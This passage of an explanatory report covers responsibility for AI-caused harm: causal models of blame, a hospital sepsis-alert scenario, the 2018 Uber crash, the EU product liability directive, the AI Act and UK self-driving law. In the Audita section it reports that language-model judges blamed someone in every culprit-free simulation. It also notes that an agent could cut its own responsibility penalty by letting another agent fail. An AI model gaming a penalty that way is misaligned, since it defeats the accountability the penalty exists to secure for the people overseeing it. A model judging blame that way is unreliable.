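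Critics answer that organisations have "no soul to blame and no body to kick" (a phrase that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci quote) and that bureaucracies produced gaps in blame long before AI. A hospital also fails Sparrow's test because it can't suffer. But it can pay compensation and change its procedures, and its managers can foresee a bad judgement and try to avoid it. The law can also make the hospital pay without finding anyone at fault.

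Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a responsibility gap and describes responsibility as a dynamic and flexible process. The replies above support the narrower conclusion that sometimes nobody deserves blame for a particular error, but people and organisations can still be responsible for the risk, for explaining what happened and for putting it right.

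### Four gaps, and what records can do about them

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that "the responsibility gap" is at least four problems. The middle column applies them to the hospital, and the last column covers whether the kind of log described earlier would help.

| Gap | Example | Would better records close it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Culpability: everyone has a valid excuse, so nobody deserves blame | The model fails in a way that nobody could have predicted | Only if the excuse is false |
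| Moral accountability: people can't explain their actions to one another | A doctor can't tell a patient why she trusted a score | Partly |
| Public accountability: a public body can't explain its decisions to a forum | A contractor chose the threshold and won't say why | Largely, if the forum can obtain them |
| Active responsibility: people don't recognise, or can't fulfil, their duty to prevent harm | A manager thinks that safety is the supplier's job | Hardly |

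Records could show that an engineer who claims a failure was unforeseeable had been warned about it. But if there was no warning, even complete records would only confirm that nobody was to blame.

For moral accountability, the doctor can use a log to recall what she saw and did, but it can't supply a reason she never had. An explanation of the model might help, but Santoni de Sio and Mecacci consider explainability neither sufficient nor always necessary. People might understand a complex system only after the harm, too late to prevent it. Conversely, a car company's manager who knowingly puts an unpredictable vehicle on the road can be culpable even if nobody can explain its behaviour.

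The public accountability gap depends most on whether records are kept. When software replaces officials' discretion, programmers and data analysts, who often work for private companies, make the important choices. A record of those choices would let a court or parliament question the people who made them, provided the contract gives the public body access to it.

Records help least with active responsibility. Staff may take more care if they know a log exists, but the log won't give an overworked nurse the time or training to act on her concerns. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's remedy includes a condition they call "tracing". For every relevant action of a system, at least one person should understand the system's abilities and limits, know that they may have to answer for what it does, and be able to do what that role requires. An auditor could ask the hospital to name that person and then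 interview them to check that they meet the condition, since the hospital could easily name someone who doesn't.

### Many hands

When no one seems responsible for a harm, often several people are, but outsiders can't work out who did what. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) illustrates this "problem of many hands" with the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. The crew member who should have closed the bow doors was asleep, nobody checked that they were shut, and the ship had no warning light to show the captain that they were open.

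In 1996, Nissenbaum listed four barriers to accountability. Two were the use of computers as scapegoats and the problem of many hands. According to Cooper and colleagues, the other two were that people treat bugs as unavoidable and that software companies own their products but disclaim liability for them.

AI products now often combine services from several companies. A hospital's chatbot might use one company's language model on a second company's computers, through an app from a third. In *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains* (2023), Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh point out that each company may see only the companies closest to it in the supply chain. They call the limit of what a company can see its "accountability horizon".

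A chain of services can also fail too often even if every company keeps its promises. If a product needs five services to work and each independently succeeds 98% of the time, as its contract requires, the product works only about 90% of the time (0.98^5). Whoever combined the services could have predicted this by multiplying the figures, but no one had a clear duty to check the whole product.

The problem of many hands, where so many people contribute to a harm that it is hard to tell who is responsible, is mainly a problem of evidence. Matching logs from all the companies involved would therefore help much more with this problem than with a true culpability gap, where no one is to blame.

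### Blaming the nearest human

People may also blame someone who had little control. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that a human operator can similarly take the blame for an accident, protecting the reputation of the technology and its makers.

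One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but the control panel showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Early accounts blamed the operators, who had misread the situation. Another case is the Air France flight that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. The autopilot switched off when ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at high altitude, stalled the plane.

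Two well-known accidents are too few to establish how often this happens, and the pilots made serious mistakes. But the accidents show how a system's design can make such mistakes more likely and still leave the operator as the obvious culprit. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, for example, prosecutors charged the safety driver but not the company.

If managers fear that no one will be responsible for an AI system's decisions, they may have a person click "approve" because that is the easiest solution.

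### A clinician with ten seconds

Imagine a doctor who has an hour to review 360 recommendations from the sepsis software. She spends ten seconds on each. She approves a recommendation not to treat a patient who needs treatment, and the patient dies.

*Owning Decisions*, an article about AI that supports human decisions, notes that people usually think it fair to blame someone only if that person knew what they were doing and had control over it. *Accountability Framework for Healthcare AI Systems* (Bagave, Westberg and colleagues, 2025) reports an argument that clinicians who rely on opaque AI lack both this knowledge and this control, so they can't be completely accountable.

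That seems too general. If the screen showed a dangerously low blood pressure in red, ten seconds was enough to notice it, and the doctor shares the blame. If she had ten minutes for each patient and chose to use ten seconds, most of the blame is hers. But if a proper review takes three minutes, 360 of them would take 18 hours. Nobody could have done that, and the manager who set the workload is far more responsible than she is. She still had a duty to tell someone that the reviews were meaningless.

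Giving people more time to review an AI system's suggestions wouldn't prevent every error. In a 2023 experiment with 27 radiologists, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues found that very experienced radiologists rated about 82% of mammograms correctly when the AI system's suggestion was right, but only about 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figure fell from about 80% to 20%. Wrong suggestions seem to have influenced even radiologists who could have reached the right answer without them.

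A human reviewer therefore needs four things before it is fair to make them responsible for an AI system's error:

- **Time** to form their own opinion, including during the busiest hour.
- **Information** about the case itself and about the system's known weaknesses, not just its recommendation.
- **Competence** to do the task without the system, and training in the mistakes it tends to make.
- **Authority** to reject the recommendation without needing permission or fearing punishment. If approving takes one click and rejecting takes a 20-minute form, the reviewer has this only on paper.

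The EU's AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but it doesn't set a minimum review time. An auditor can check review times in the log. The hospital could also include deliberately wrong recommendations in a training session and count how many the reviewers catch.

If any of the four is missing, more of the responsibility belongs to whoever designed the review. Bagave and colleagues want everyone involved to be jointly accountable, partly to avoid scapegoating. Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, also favour sharing responsibility. Sharing it is fairer than leaving it all to the doctor, but could recreate the problem of many hands unless each party knows its share.

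Meeting these conditions also takes a lot of expert time. Matthias dismisses the idea of having an expert check every output because, if enough experts were available, nobody would need the machine. That isn't always true, since a second opinion can improve a decision. But a hospital that bought the software to save doctors' time won't want them to spend 18 hours checking the recommendations it produces in one hour.

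### A chain of agents that nobody reads

Now suppose there is no reviewer. One AI agent summarises a patient's file, a second uses the summary to order medicine, and a third sends the order to the pharmacy's machine. The first agent leaves out an allergy to penicillin, and the patient receives penicillin and dies.

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) warns that when agents trigger one another's actions, responsibility spreads across owners, users and designers in ways that "resist clean attribution". *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies Matthias's argument to such systems, saying that neither an agent's developer nor the user who instructed it can predict what it will do. According to *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a chain of many agents may have no single logical end where responsibility stops.

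But in this hospital, someone decided that no person would read the orders. They didn't know about or control the fatal order, but they knew, or should have known, that summaries sometimes omit things. They could have made the second agent check the allergy list directly, or kept a pharmacist to read the orders. So the hospital is responsible for the risk it created, and the person who removed the pharmacist probably deserves some of the blame.

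If the pharmacist read only a sample of the orders, she would be responsible for reading those carefully, but not for the rest. If she read one order in 50 and the fault affected one in 1,000, she would see only about one faulty order in every 50,000 orders. Whoever chose the size of the sample would be responsible for the faulty orders left out of it.

Responsibility is harder to assign if the agents belong to different organisations and nobody planned the chain. The hospital's agent might find a supplier's agent online and order from it. Even then, each organisation chose to let its agent deal with unfamiliar agents, and can be held responsible for that choice.

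An AI agent with no identifiable owner comes closest to leaving a harm with no one responsible. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) notes that some autonomous agents may have no human operator, and suggests finding ways to hold the AI itself or an associated entity accountable. A hospital can avoid depending on such agents by refusing orders and deliveries from any agent whose owner it can't identify. If it accepts them anyway, it has chosen to expose its patients to that risk.

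## Tracing an outcome to its causes and measuring shares of responsibility

When several people may be responsible for a death, an investigator has to find out whose actions made a difference. Lawyers often start with the "but-for" test, under which one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. The test fails when two causes were each enough to produce the outcome.

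Suppose two things went wrong on the night the patient died. Someone had raised the alarm threshold to 0.40, so the software sent no page for a score of 0.31. A nurse had also left the ward's phone in a drawer. With the old threshold of 0.30, the software would have sent a page, but nobody would have heard it and the patient would still have died. The patient would also have died if the nurse had been carrying the phone, because no page was sent. By the but-for test, neither mistake caused the death, and each person could use the other's mistake as an excuse.

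### Structural causal models

A structural causal model describes a situation as a set of variables, with equations for how some of them depend on others. For that night, three are enough:

- The software sends a page if the threshold is 0.30.
- The nurse hears the page if the software sends it and the nurse is carrying the phone.
- The patient survives if the nurse hears the page.

The threshold and the phone's location are inputs to these equations, which determine every other value. To answer a "what if" question, an investigator changes one value and works through the equations again.

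The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl used such models to define an actual cause, meaning a cause of one particular event. Roughly, a factor is an actual cause if the outcome depends on it, either as things were or once the investigator changes some other factors. The patient's survival would have depended on the threshold if the nurse had been carrying the phone, and on whether the nurse was carrying the phone if the threshold had been 0.30, so both mistakes count as causes.

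Further conditions keep the definition from counting too many things as causes. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) discusses two children, Suzy and Billy, who throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Billy's would have shattered it a moment later, but most people would say that only Suzy broke the bottle. The definition gives this answer if the model has separate variables for whether each rock hits the bottle, because Billy's rock never hits it.

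An investigator can refine the hospital's model in the same way, by adding a variable for whether a page went unheard in the drawer. The software never sent a page, so none went unheard. If the investigator holds fixed that no page went unheard, the threshold, not the phone, caused the death.

The verdict on the nurse therefore depends on how much detail the investigator includes. Halpern regards this as a strength, because adding a variable for how something happened shows that the modeller cares about how it happened. But an investigator can also pick the model that clears a particular person. Halpern says he knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition of causation is the right one, and he settles for showing that a definition is useful.

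Omissions raise a similar difficulty. A surgeon on another floor could have saved the patient by coming into the room, but nobody would call her absence a cause. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) therefore reviews a refined definition of causation that takes into account what is normal or typical.

### Degree of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), go beyond sorting factors into causes and non-causes. They define a factor's degree of responsibility for an outcome as

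1 / (k + 1)

where k is the least number of other changes needed before this factor alone decides the outcome. A factor that is not a cause has a degree of 0.

In the main example, 11 people vote. If the result is 11 to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any one voter could change the winner, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. If the result is 6 to 5, each winning voter could have changed it alone, so each has a degree of 1.

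| Result | Other votes that must change (k) | Degree of each winning voter | Total for the winning side |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 11–0 | 5 | 1/6 | 1.83 |
| 8–3 | 2 | 1/3 | 2.67 |
| 6–5 | 0 | 1 | 6 |

These degrees measure how critical each factor was. As the totals show, they are not shares of a whole, so a hospital could not use them directly to divide a compensation bill. Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. In *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, Chockler (2016) reports that the measure roughly matches how people allocate responsibility.

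A hospital might have three redundant checks for sepsis, any one of which is enough to save the patient: the software, a nurse's round and a doctor's evening visit. Another hospital might rely on a chain of three steps that must all work: the software sends a page, the phone rings and a nurse responds.

| | Redundant checks (one is enough) | Chain (all three are necessary) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All three work and the patient survives | 1/3 each for the survival | 1 each for the survival |
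| All three fail and the patient dies | 1 each for the death | 1/3 each for the death |

When all the redundant checks fail, any one of them could have saved the patient, so k is 0 for each and each is fully responsible. Adding another check therefore makes patients safer without reducing anyone's responsibility if they all fail. Chockler and Halpern suggest that designers use the measure in advance. If each component's degree of responsibility for a good outcome is 1/3, the system can survive two failures at once.

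The result for the chain is more troubling, because a careless nurse's degree of responsibility falls from 1 to 1/3 when two other steps also fail. Chockler and Halpern point out that American tort law often does not reduce one wrongdoer's responsibility merely because there was another.

The measure also ignores the size of a contribution. In another of their examples, one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on a porch and another dumps 100. The porch can bear only 999 pounds, so it collapses. Chockler and Halpern give both people a degree of 1/2, although by their own formula it should be 1, because the porch would have held without either load. Either way, the degrees are equal, which seems unfair to the person who dumped 100 pounds. Chockler and Halpern propose weighting the loads, but that doesn't help here, because each load was decisive without any other change.

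### Degree of blame

The degree of responsibility assumes that the investigator knows all the facts. People have to act without knowing them, so Chockler and Halpern define a separate degree of blame. A person's degree of blame is their average degree of responsibility across the situations they considered possible before acting, weighted by how likely they thought each one was.

In one example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner. Only one rifle has a live bullet, and none of the marksmen knows which. The one who fired the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the prisoner's death, and the others have 0. But if each marksman thought he had a one-in-ten chance of firing the live bullet, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

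The same calculation works for the clinician who raised the threshold. Perhaps she thought there was a 90% chance that nurses would catch any case the software missed. Her degree of responsibility for a death would be 0 if they would catch it and 1 if they wouldn't, so her degree of blame is 0.1. If she should have read ward records showing that nurses skipped their rounds on half of all nights, her degree of blame rises to 0.5.

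The formula doesn't specify which of these figures to use. Chockler and Halpern discuss a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing about a side effect that is well documented in the medical literature. His degree of blame for the patient's death is 0 if it is based on what he knew, but high if it is based on what he should have known. A lawyer would try to persuade the court to use the second standard.

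Investigators can also use what they know after the harm to estimate the probability that a change caused it. If the higher threshold increased the share of missed sepsis cases from 10% to 15%, and the hospital kept no scores, there is a one-in-three chance that the change made the difference for any particular missed patient. Chockler and Halpern do a similar calculation for a farmer whose insecticide raises a neighbour's risk of catching a cold from 20% to 30%. If a cold costs the neighbour $300, they attribute $100 of it to the spraying. If the hospital logged the scores, it can often tell whether the change affected a particular patient. The new threshold prevented a page for a patient who scored 0.31, while a patient who scored 0.22 would not have triggered one under either threshold.

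Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave people's intentions and the alternatives open to them out of both measures, so neither is a moral verdict. They note that President Truman was partly responsible for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but that judging whether he acted wrongly also requires considering what else he could have done. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025) proposes a way to estimate after an accident whether an AI system's behaviour was directed at the harmful outcome. This might help to distinguish a system that malfunctioned from one that pursued the wrong goal, but it would not show what the system's makers intended.

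### Checking a design before anything goes wrong

Kacianka and Pretschner (2021), in *Designing Accountable Systems*, use causal models earlier, while engineers can still change the system. Their method has four steps:

1. Choose the event for which someone should be accountable, such as a missed case of sepsis.
2. List the people and organisations that could be accountable for it. Software doesn't qualify.
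3. Choose a definition of accountability and draw it as a causal pattern.
4. Check whether the system contains the pattern, and change the design if it doesn't.

For the third step, Kacianka and Pretschner take one definition from the political scientist Staffan Lindberg. In it, a "principal" hands power to someone, can demand an explanation of how that person used it, and can punish a refusal to explain. In the causal pattern, the person's action leads to an outcome, often through an intermediary such as software, and the outcome affects the principal. They draw Bovens's definition the same way. They see timing as the main difference, because they read Bovens as requiring regular reports, while Lindberg's principal asks for an explanation when there is a reason to.

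Many organisations instead use a role chart called RACI, which lists who is responsible for doing a task, who is accountable for it, who is consulted and who is informed. Its pattern is more demanding because exactly one accountable person must instruct whoever does the task, and the consultation must feed into the decision.

If a clinician can change the hospital's threshold alone, the system may fit Lindberg's pattern, but it doesn't fit the role chart. To fix this, the hospital could make the software reject any new threshold until the medical director has approved it and the nurses have commented. Fitting Lindberg's pattern is still not enough for accountability, because a principal might never ask for an explanation and the software can't make them ask.

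Designers can also use the model to decide what to log. The values that come from outside the equations determine all the others, so in principle a log of those values is enough to reconstruct an event. Designers can leave out variables that have no effect on the outcome, which saves storage and protects privacy. Kacianka and Pretschner give skin colour and religion as examples.

This helps find gaps in a log, but using it to justify recording less is riskier. An investigator who infers from the score and the threshold that the software sent a page is assuming that the software worked, which may be the point in dispute. If a hospital doesn't record patients' ethnicity because the model supposedly ignores it, an auditor will struggle to check whether the model does ignore it.

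### The 2018 Uber crash

Kacianka and Pretschner apply their method to the first known case of an automated car killing a pedestrian. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

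Uber had installed its own driving system in a Volvo. The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a cyclist, and never predicted her path correctly. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had designed it to brake hard only if that could prevent the crash, and otherwise to rely on the safety driver. The driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was streaming a television show on her phone, according to its records, and looked up about one second before the impact. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking.

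Kacianka and Pretschner compare three ways to divide control of such a car. In their simplified model, the car hits the pedestrian unless Uber's software, the Volvo's brake or the driver changes its path.

| Design | Could the driver have prevented the crash? | Who could be accountable? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The driver can take over at any time | Yes | Uber and the driver |
| The driver's commands go through the software | Only if the software obeys | Uber and perhaps the driver |
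| The driver has no control | No | Uber |

The test of the first design starts with nobody trying to avoid the crash and then changes one value at a time. An attempt by either Uber or the driver would have prevented the crash, so both are causes, and Chockler and Halpern's formula gives each a degree of responsibility of 1. In the third design, the driver's attempt changes nothing, so she can't be a cause and therefore can't be accountable. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) has a similar example, in which a lorry hits a car that brakes at a yellow light. The lorry was too heavy for its driver to have prevented the collision by braking.

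Kacianka and Pretschner find accountability clearest in the third design, where only Uber is left. They add that manufacturers might prefer the other two, because a human in the loop makes it less clear who is accountable for the system's mistakes. But clear accountability does not make a car safe. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force, and the third design removes that chance. A single accountable party also seems unnecessary, since Uber and the driver could each have explained their own part.

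The example also shows how easily a modeling choice can make the wrong party a cause. Kacianka and Pretschner use one variable both for Uber's attempts to change the car's path and for its power to switch off the Volvo's brake. In their calculation for the crash, this variable is "false", so in the model the brake is off because Volvo left it off, and Volvo is counted as a cause. In reality, Uber had switched the brake off. If the switch has its own variable, Volvo is no longer a cause.

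### What the investigators and the courts decided

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the driver's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system. It listed Uber's poor assessment of risks, weak supervision of drivers and lack of measures against their inattention as contributing factors, and traced all three to an inadequate safety culture. Uber could review videos of its drivers but rarely did. The NTSB also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle tests.

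According to Fortune (2019), Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one less than five months before the crash. Uber told investigators that its later software would have recognised Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. A model with a single variable for "Uber" leaves out most of these decisions. With separate variables for the second crew member, the supervision and the software, an investigator could ask which of them, if changed, would have saved Herzberg.

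The NTSB does not assign fault or blame, and US law bars the use of its reports in civil lawsuits for damages. Its distinction between a probable cause and contributing factors therefore does not rank the parties by guilt.

Streetsblog SF (2019) reports that Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family. In March 2019, the prosecutor Sheila Polk found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. Her office had taken the case because the local prosecutors had previously worked with Uber. Her letter (Polk, 2019) gives no reasons for this conclusion, and it returned the driver's case to the local prosecutors for further review.

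Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty in July 2023 to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (Billeaud and Snow, 2023, *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*). Under the plea agreement, the offence would become a misdemeanour if she met the conditions of her probation, according to ABC15.

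In the simple causal model, Uber and the driver are equally critical, but only the driver faced charges. This shows how little a causal degree can predict about a legal outcome. It doesn't prove that the prosecutors were wrong, because criminal guilt depends on more than causation.

### Duties and causes among AI agents

Two actions can contribute equally to an outcome but differ greatly in how far they breach a duty. If a nurse correctly passes on a false laboratory result, the message may contribute as much to a patient's death as the laboratory's mistake, but the nurse has done nothing wrong. The nurse who left the phone in the drawer did breach a duty, but that mistake may not have changed the outcome.

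*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) separates the two in a method for groups of AI agents, robots and people. For each participant, it records which duties applied, whether the participant breached them, whether the breach made a difference to the outcome, and how much harm followed. It calculates degrees of causation much as Chockler and Halpern do, from signed, tamper-evident messages. It then reruns the incident without each suspected cause to check that the harm becomes less likely.

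Who is found culpable depends heavily on the standard of duty applied. When Du and Chen kept the causal facts fixed and changed only that standard, the verdict changed in 69.8% of cases. An investigator who reports a verdict without listing the duties it relies on leaves out much of the reasoning.

Requiring a breach also protects innocent agents from blame when a malicious agent makes them a cause of harm. For example, a malicious agent could give the patient the wrong drug only if the scheduling agent sends its usual message, which would make that message a but-for cause of the harm. Du and Chen prove that, under their assumptions, such tricks can make an agent that follows its rules a cause, but can't make it culpable.

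In 300 simulated accidents with no culprit, language models acting as judges blamed someone in every run, even though the instructions allowed the answer "NONE". This should concern any hospital that plans to have a chatbot read its logs. Audita blamed nobody, but its perfect record in the simulations is less impressive because the simulator followed known rules. In tests with language models that solved maths problems together, Audita's average error was 0.159, compared with 0.589 for a language-model judge, where 0 is perfect.

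*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) covers agents whose actions have uncertain effects and that weigh goals, such as a short journey, against a penalty for responsibility in a collision. Designers should choose that penalty carefully, because if it depends only on a degree like 1/(k + 1), an agent in a chain could reduce its own penalty by letting another agent fail too.

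Incomplete records can undermine all these methods. In an example from *Auditable Agents* (2026), one agent gives a task to a second, which uses an outside service that returns sensitive data. The log shows the second agent's request but not who started the task. An investigator who builds a causal model from this log will leave out the first agent.

A causal model also needs to represent how each component behaves, and nobody can write a simple equation for a large neural network. Investigators can run a stored copy of the network instead, but Du and Chen's exact results require components that always give the same output for the same input. For a model on a provider's servers, investigators can only estimate how much a change would have reduced the risk.

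## How the law assigns liability for an AI system's harm

A causal model can show whose actions made a difference to a death, but not who is legally liable for it. Liability depends on the kind of law under which the case is brought, because each kind requires proof of different facts.

### One death under three kinds of law

Take the patient who died after a clinician had raised the alarm threshold from 0.30 to 0.40.

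| | Fault liability | Strict product liability | Regulatory penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who brings the case | The family, usually against the hospital | The family, against the supplier | A public authority, against either |
| What they must prove | The hospital was careless, and this caused the death | The software was defective, and this caused the death | The hospital or supplier broke a rule |
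| What they need not prove | That the software was defective | That anyone was careless | That anyone came to harm |
| Who gets the money | The family | The family | The state |

In a fault case, the court compares the hospital with a reasonably careful one. In 1947, the American judge Learned Hand put the idea into a formula, under which it is careless to skip a precaution if

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent and L is the size of that harm. Suppose that testing the new threshold on stored cases would have cost €20,000 and cut the risk of a death, valued at €3 million, by one percentage point. The test was then worth €30,000, so skipping it was careless. Judges rarely have such figures, but they weigh the same things.

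Causation can be harder to prove than carelessness. If an earlier page would have saved only 40% of patients in this condition, the family could lose in many courts, because they must show that the patient would probably have survived if the page had come earlier.

In a product case, the family has to prove a defect but not carelessness. It might argue that safe software would not let anyone with a ward password raise the threshold without a warning. A regulator has the easiest task. It could fine the hospital for leaving untrained staff in charge of the software even if every patient had survived, but the fine would not help the family.

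### The EU's new rules on defective products

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985 and counts software as a product. It doesn't apply to free and open-source software supplied non-commercially. It covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, while older ones stay under the 1985 rules. The original wording, which the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* repeats, was "after 9 December 2026", which left products launched on that day under neither set of rules until a correction in May 2026.

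A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, a product's ability to keep learning after its sale. If a product's purpose is to prevent harm, they must also consider any failure to prevent it. This helps the family, because the sepsis software exists to prevent deaths like this one. But it doesn't settle the case, because nobody is entitled to expect an alarm that catches nine in ten cases to catch all of them.

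The manufacturer is liable, and so is the maker of a defective component, such as the language model inside a chatbot. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the family can also claim from the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. When several companies are liable, the family can demand the full sum from any one of them, and the companies must settle their shares among themselves. This spares the victim much of the problem of many hands. A supplier can't avoid liability through a clause in its contract or because someone else's mistake, such as the phone in the drawer, contributed to the harm, although a victim's own fault can reduce the payment.

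Manufacturers normally have a defence if the defect probably arose after the sale. They lose it if the defect came from an update under their control, or from their failure to supply a necessary safety update. Unless a member state has removed it, they keep a separate defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time. A family could therefore still go without compensation in the hardest cases in the debate about responsibility gaps.

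The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage and data loss. A parent who lost only money because of the Dutch tax authority's model would have to claim compensation under another law.

### How missing records can cost a defendant the case

The family must in principle prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But the supplier has most of the evidence, so the directive allows the burden to shift:

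1. The family presents enough facts to make its claim plausible, such as a diagnosis of sepsis and a pager that never received a page.
2. The court orders the supplier to disclose the relevant evidence at its disposal, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The judge can protect trade secrets, and can require the supplier to present the evidence in an understandable form.
3. If the supplier doesn't disclose it, the court presumes that the software was defective.
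4. Once the family has established a defect, the court presumes that it caused the death if deaths of this kind are typical of such a defect. Courts have yet to decide whether a defect presumed in step 3 is enough for this.
5. The supplier can rebut either presumption, but to do so it needs evidence.

If the supplier kept the patient's readings, the score and the settings, it could show that the model worked and that the hospital's threshold had prevented the page from being sent. Without these records, it may lose even if its software was sound. In the Horizon cases, the subpostmasters lost because they lacked the records.

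A supplier that never kept a log, by contrast, has nothing to disclose. The court must still presume a defect if the family faces excessive difficulty in proving one and shows that one is likely. It must also presume one if the software broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm. The family could argue that the AI Act's logging duty will be such a rule once it applies. But either way the family must prove something more, so a supplier that expects its logs to be damaging might still prefer not to keep any.

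The time limits on claims are another reason to keep records. A victim has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable. The right to compensation usually expires ten years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if an injury was slow to appear. A supplier that deletes its logs after six months, the AI Act's usual minimum, could face a claim years later without the logs that might help rebut it.

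The disclosure rule binds only the defendant, but the settings file may belong to the hospital. If the family sues only the supplier, it has to rely on national law to get the hospital's records.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed similar help for people who sue over someone's fault. Its AI Liability Directive would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A family that sues the hospital for carelessness therefore depends on national rules of evidence, which vary across the EU.

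### What the AI Act asks of providers and deployers

The AI Act sets duties, and a breach can be evidence in a lawsuit, but the Act doesn't give victims a right to compensation. Its rules for high-risk systems, which start to apply in December 2027, make the provider responsible for the design. The provider must manage risks, test and document the system, make human oversight possible, correct faults after the sale and report serious incidents.

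The deployer is responsible for how it uses the system. It must follow the provider's instructions, appoint competent people to oversee the system and check that any input data under its control are suitable. If the system appears dangerous, the deployer must stop using it and inform the provider. In the hospital example, the deployer would be mostly responsible for a broken laboratory feed, and the provider for a faulty update. Responsibility for the threshold depends on the provider's instructions. If they required a threshold below 0.35, the hospital broke them, but if they didn't mention the threshold, the provider would have to explain the omission.

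A deployer takes on the provider's duties if it:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system
- substantially modifies the system in a way that the provider's conformity assessment did not foresee
- gives a system a new purpose that makes it high-risk, for example by using an ordinary chatbot to decide which emergency patients a doctor sees first

A hospital that tunes the sepsis model to its own patients, as Epic's second version allows, would probably remain a deployer because the provider had planned for this tuning. In the chatbot example, the original provider would no longer count as the provider of that system. It would usually still have to give the hospital information, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

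General-purpose models have separate rules, which the Commission enforces. Their providers have had duties since August 2025, but European Parliament Research notes that the Commission could not fine them until 2 August 2026. Since then, the Commission has also been able to demand documents, test a model itself, order a provider to reduce a serious risk, and restrict or recall the model. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

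### Naming the responsible company in advance

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 assigns some of the responsibility for a self-driving car before any accident happens. A company that wants the government to authorise a car as self-driving must name an "authorised self-driving entity", usually the manufacturer or the software developer. This entity answers to the regulator for how the car drives, and must have a good reputation and enough money to meet its obligations. It commits a crime if it gives the regulator false safety information or withholds relevant information.

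The person in the driving seat becomes the "user-in-charge". While the car drives itself, they are immune from prosecution for how it drives, for example if the software breaks the speed limit. They remain responsible for matters such as insurance. If the car signals them to take over, their immunity ends when the time allowed for doing so runs out. If nobody on board has to be ready to drive, a licensed operator oversees the journey.

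The immunity covers criminal offences but not compensation. Under a 2018 law, the insurer of a self-driving car must compensate the victim first and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. The victim therefore doesn't have to work out whether a sensor, an update or a person caused the crash.

The 2024 Act is law, but most of this legal scheme is not operating yet. In June 2025, the government said it would implement the Act fully in the second half of 2027, with small pilots of driverless taxis and buses from spring 2026. On that timetable, no private driver has the immunity yet. The immunity would never cover someone using a driver-assistance system that requires constant attention, so the Act also restricts marketing that could make such a system sound self-driving.

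### Benavides v. Tesla

A US jury had to divide responsibility for a crash involving such a system. On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, switched on, when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. She died, and he was severely injured.

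Her family sued Tesla in 2021 and Angulo did so in 2022. They had already sued McGee, who settled. Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom dismissed the claims of defective manufacturing and negligent misrepresentation, according to Fortune (2025). The claims of defective design and inadequate warnings went to the jury. Bloom also let the plaintiffs seek punitive damages because a reasonable jury could find that Tesla had recklessly disregarded human life.

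#### The missing data

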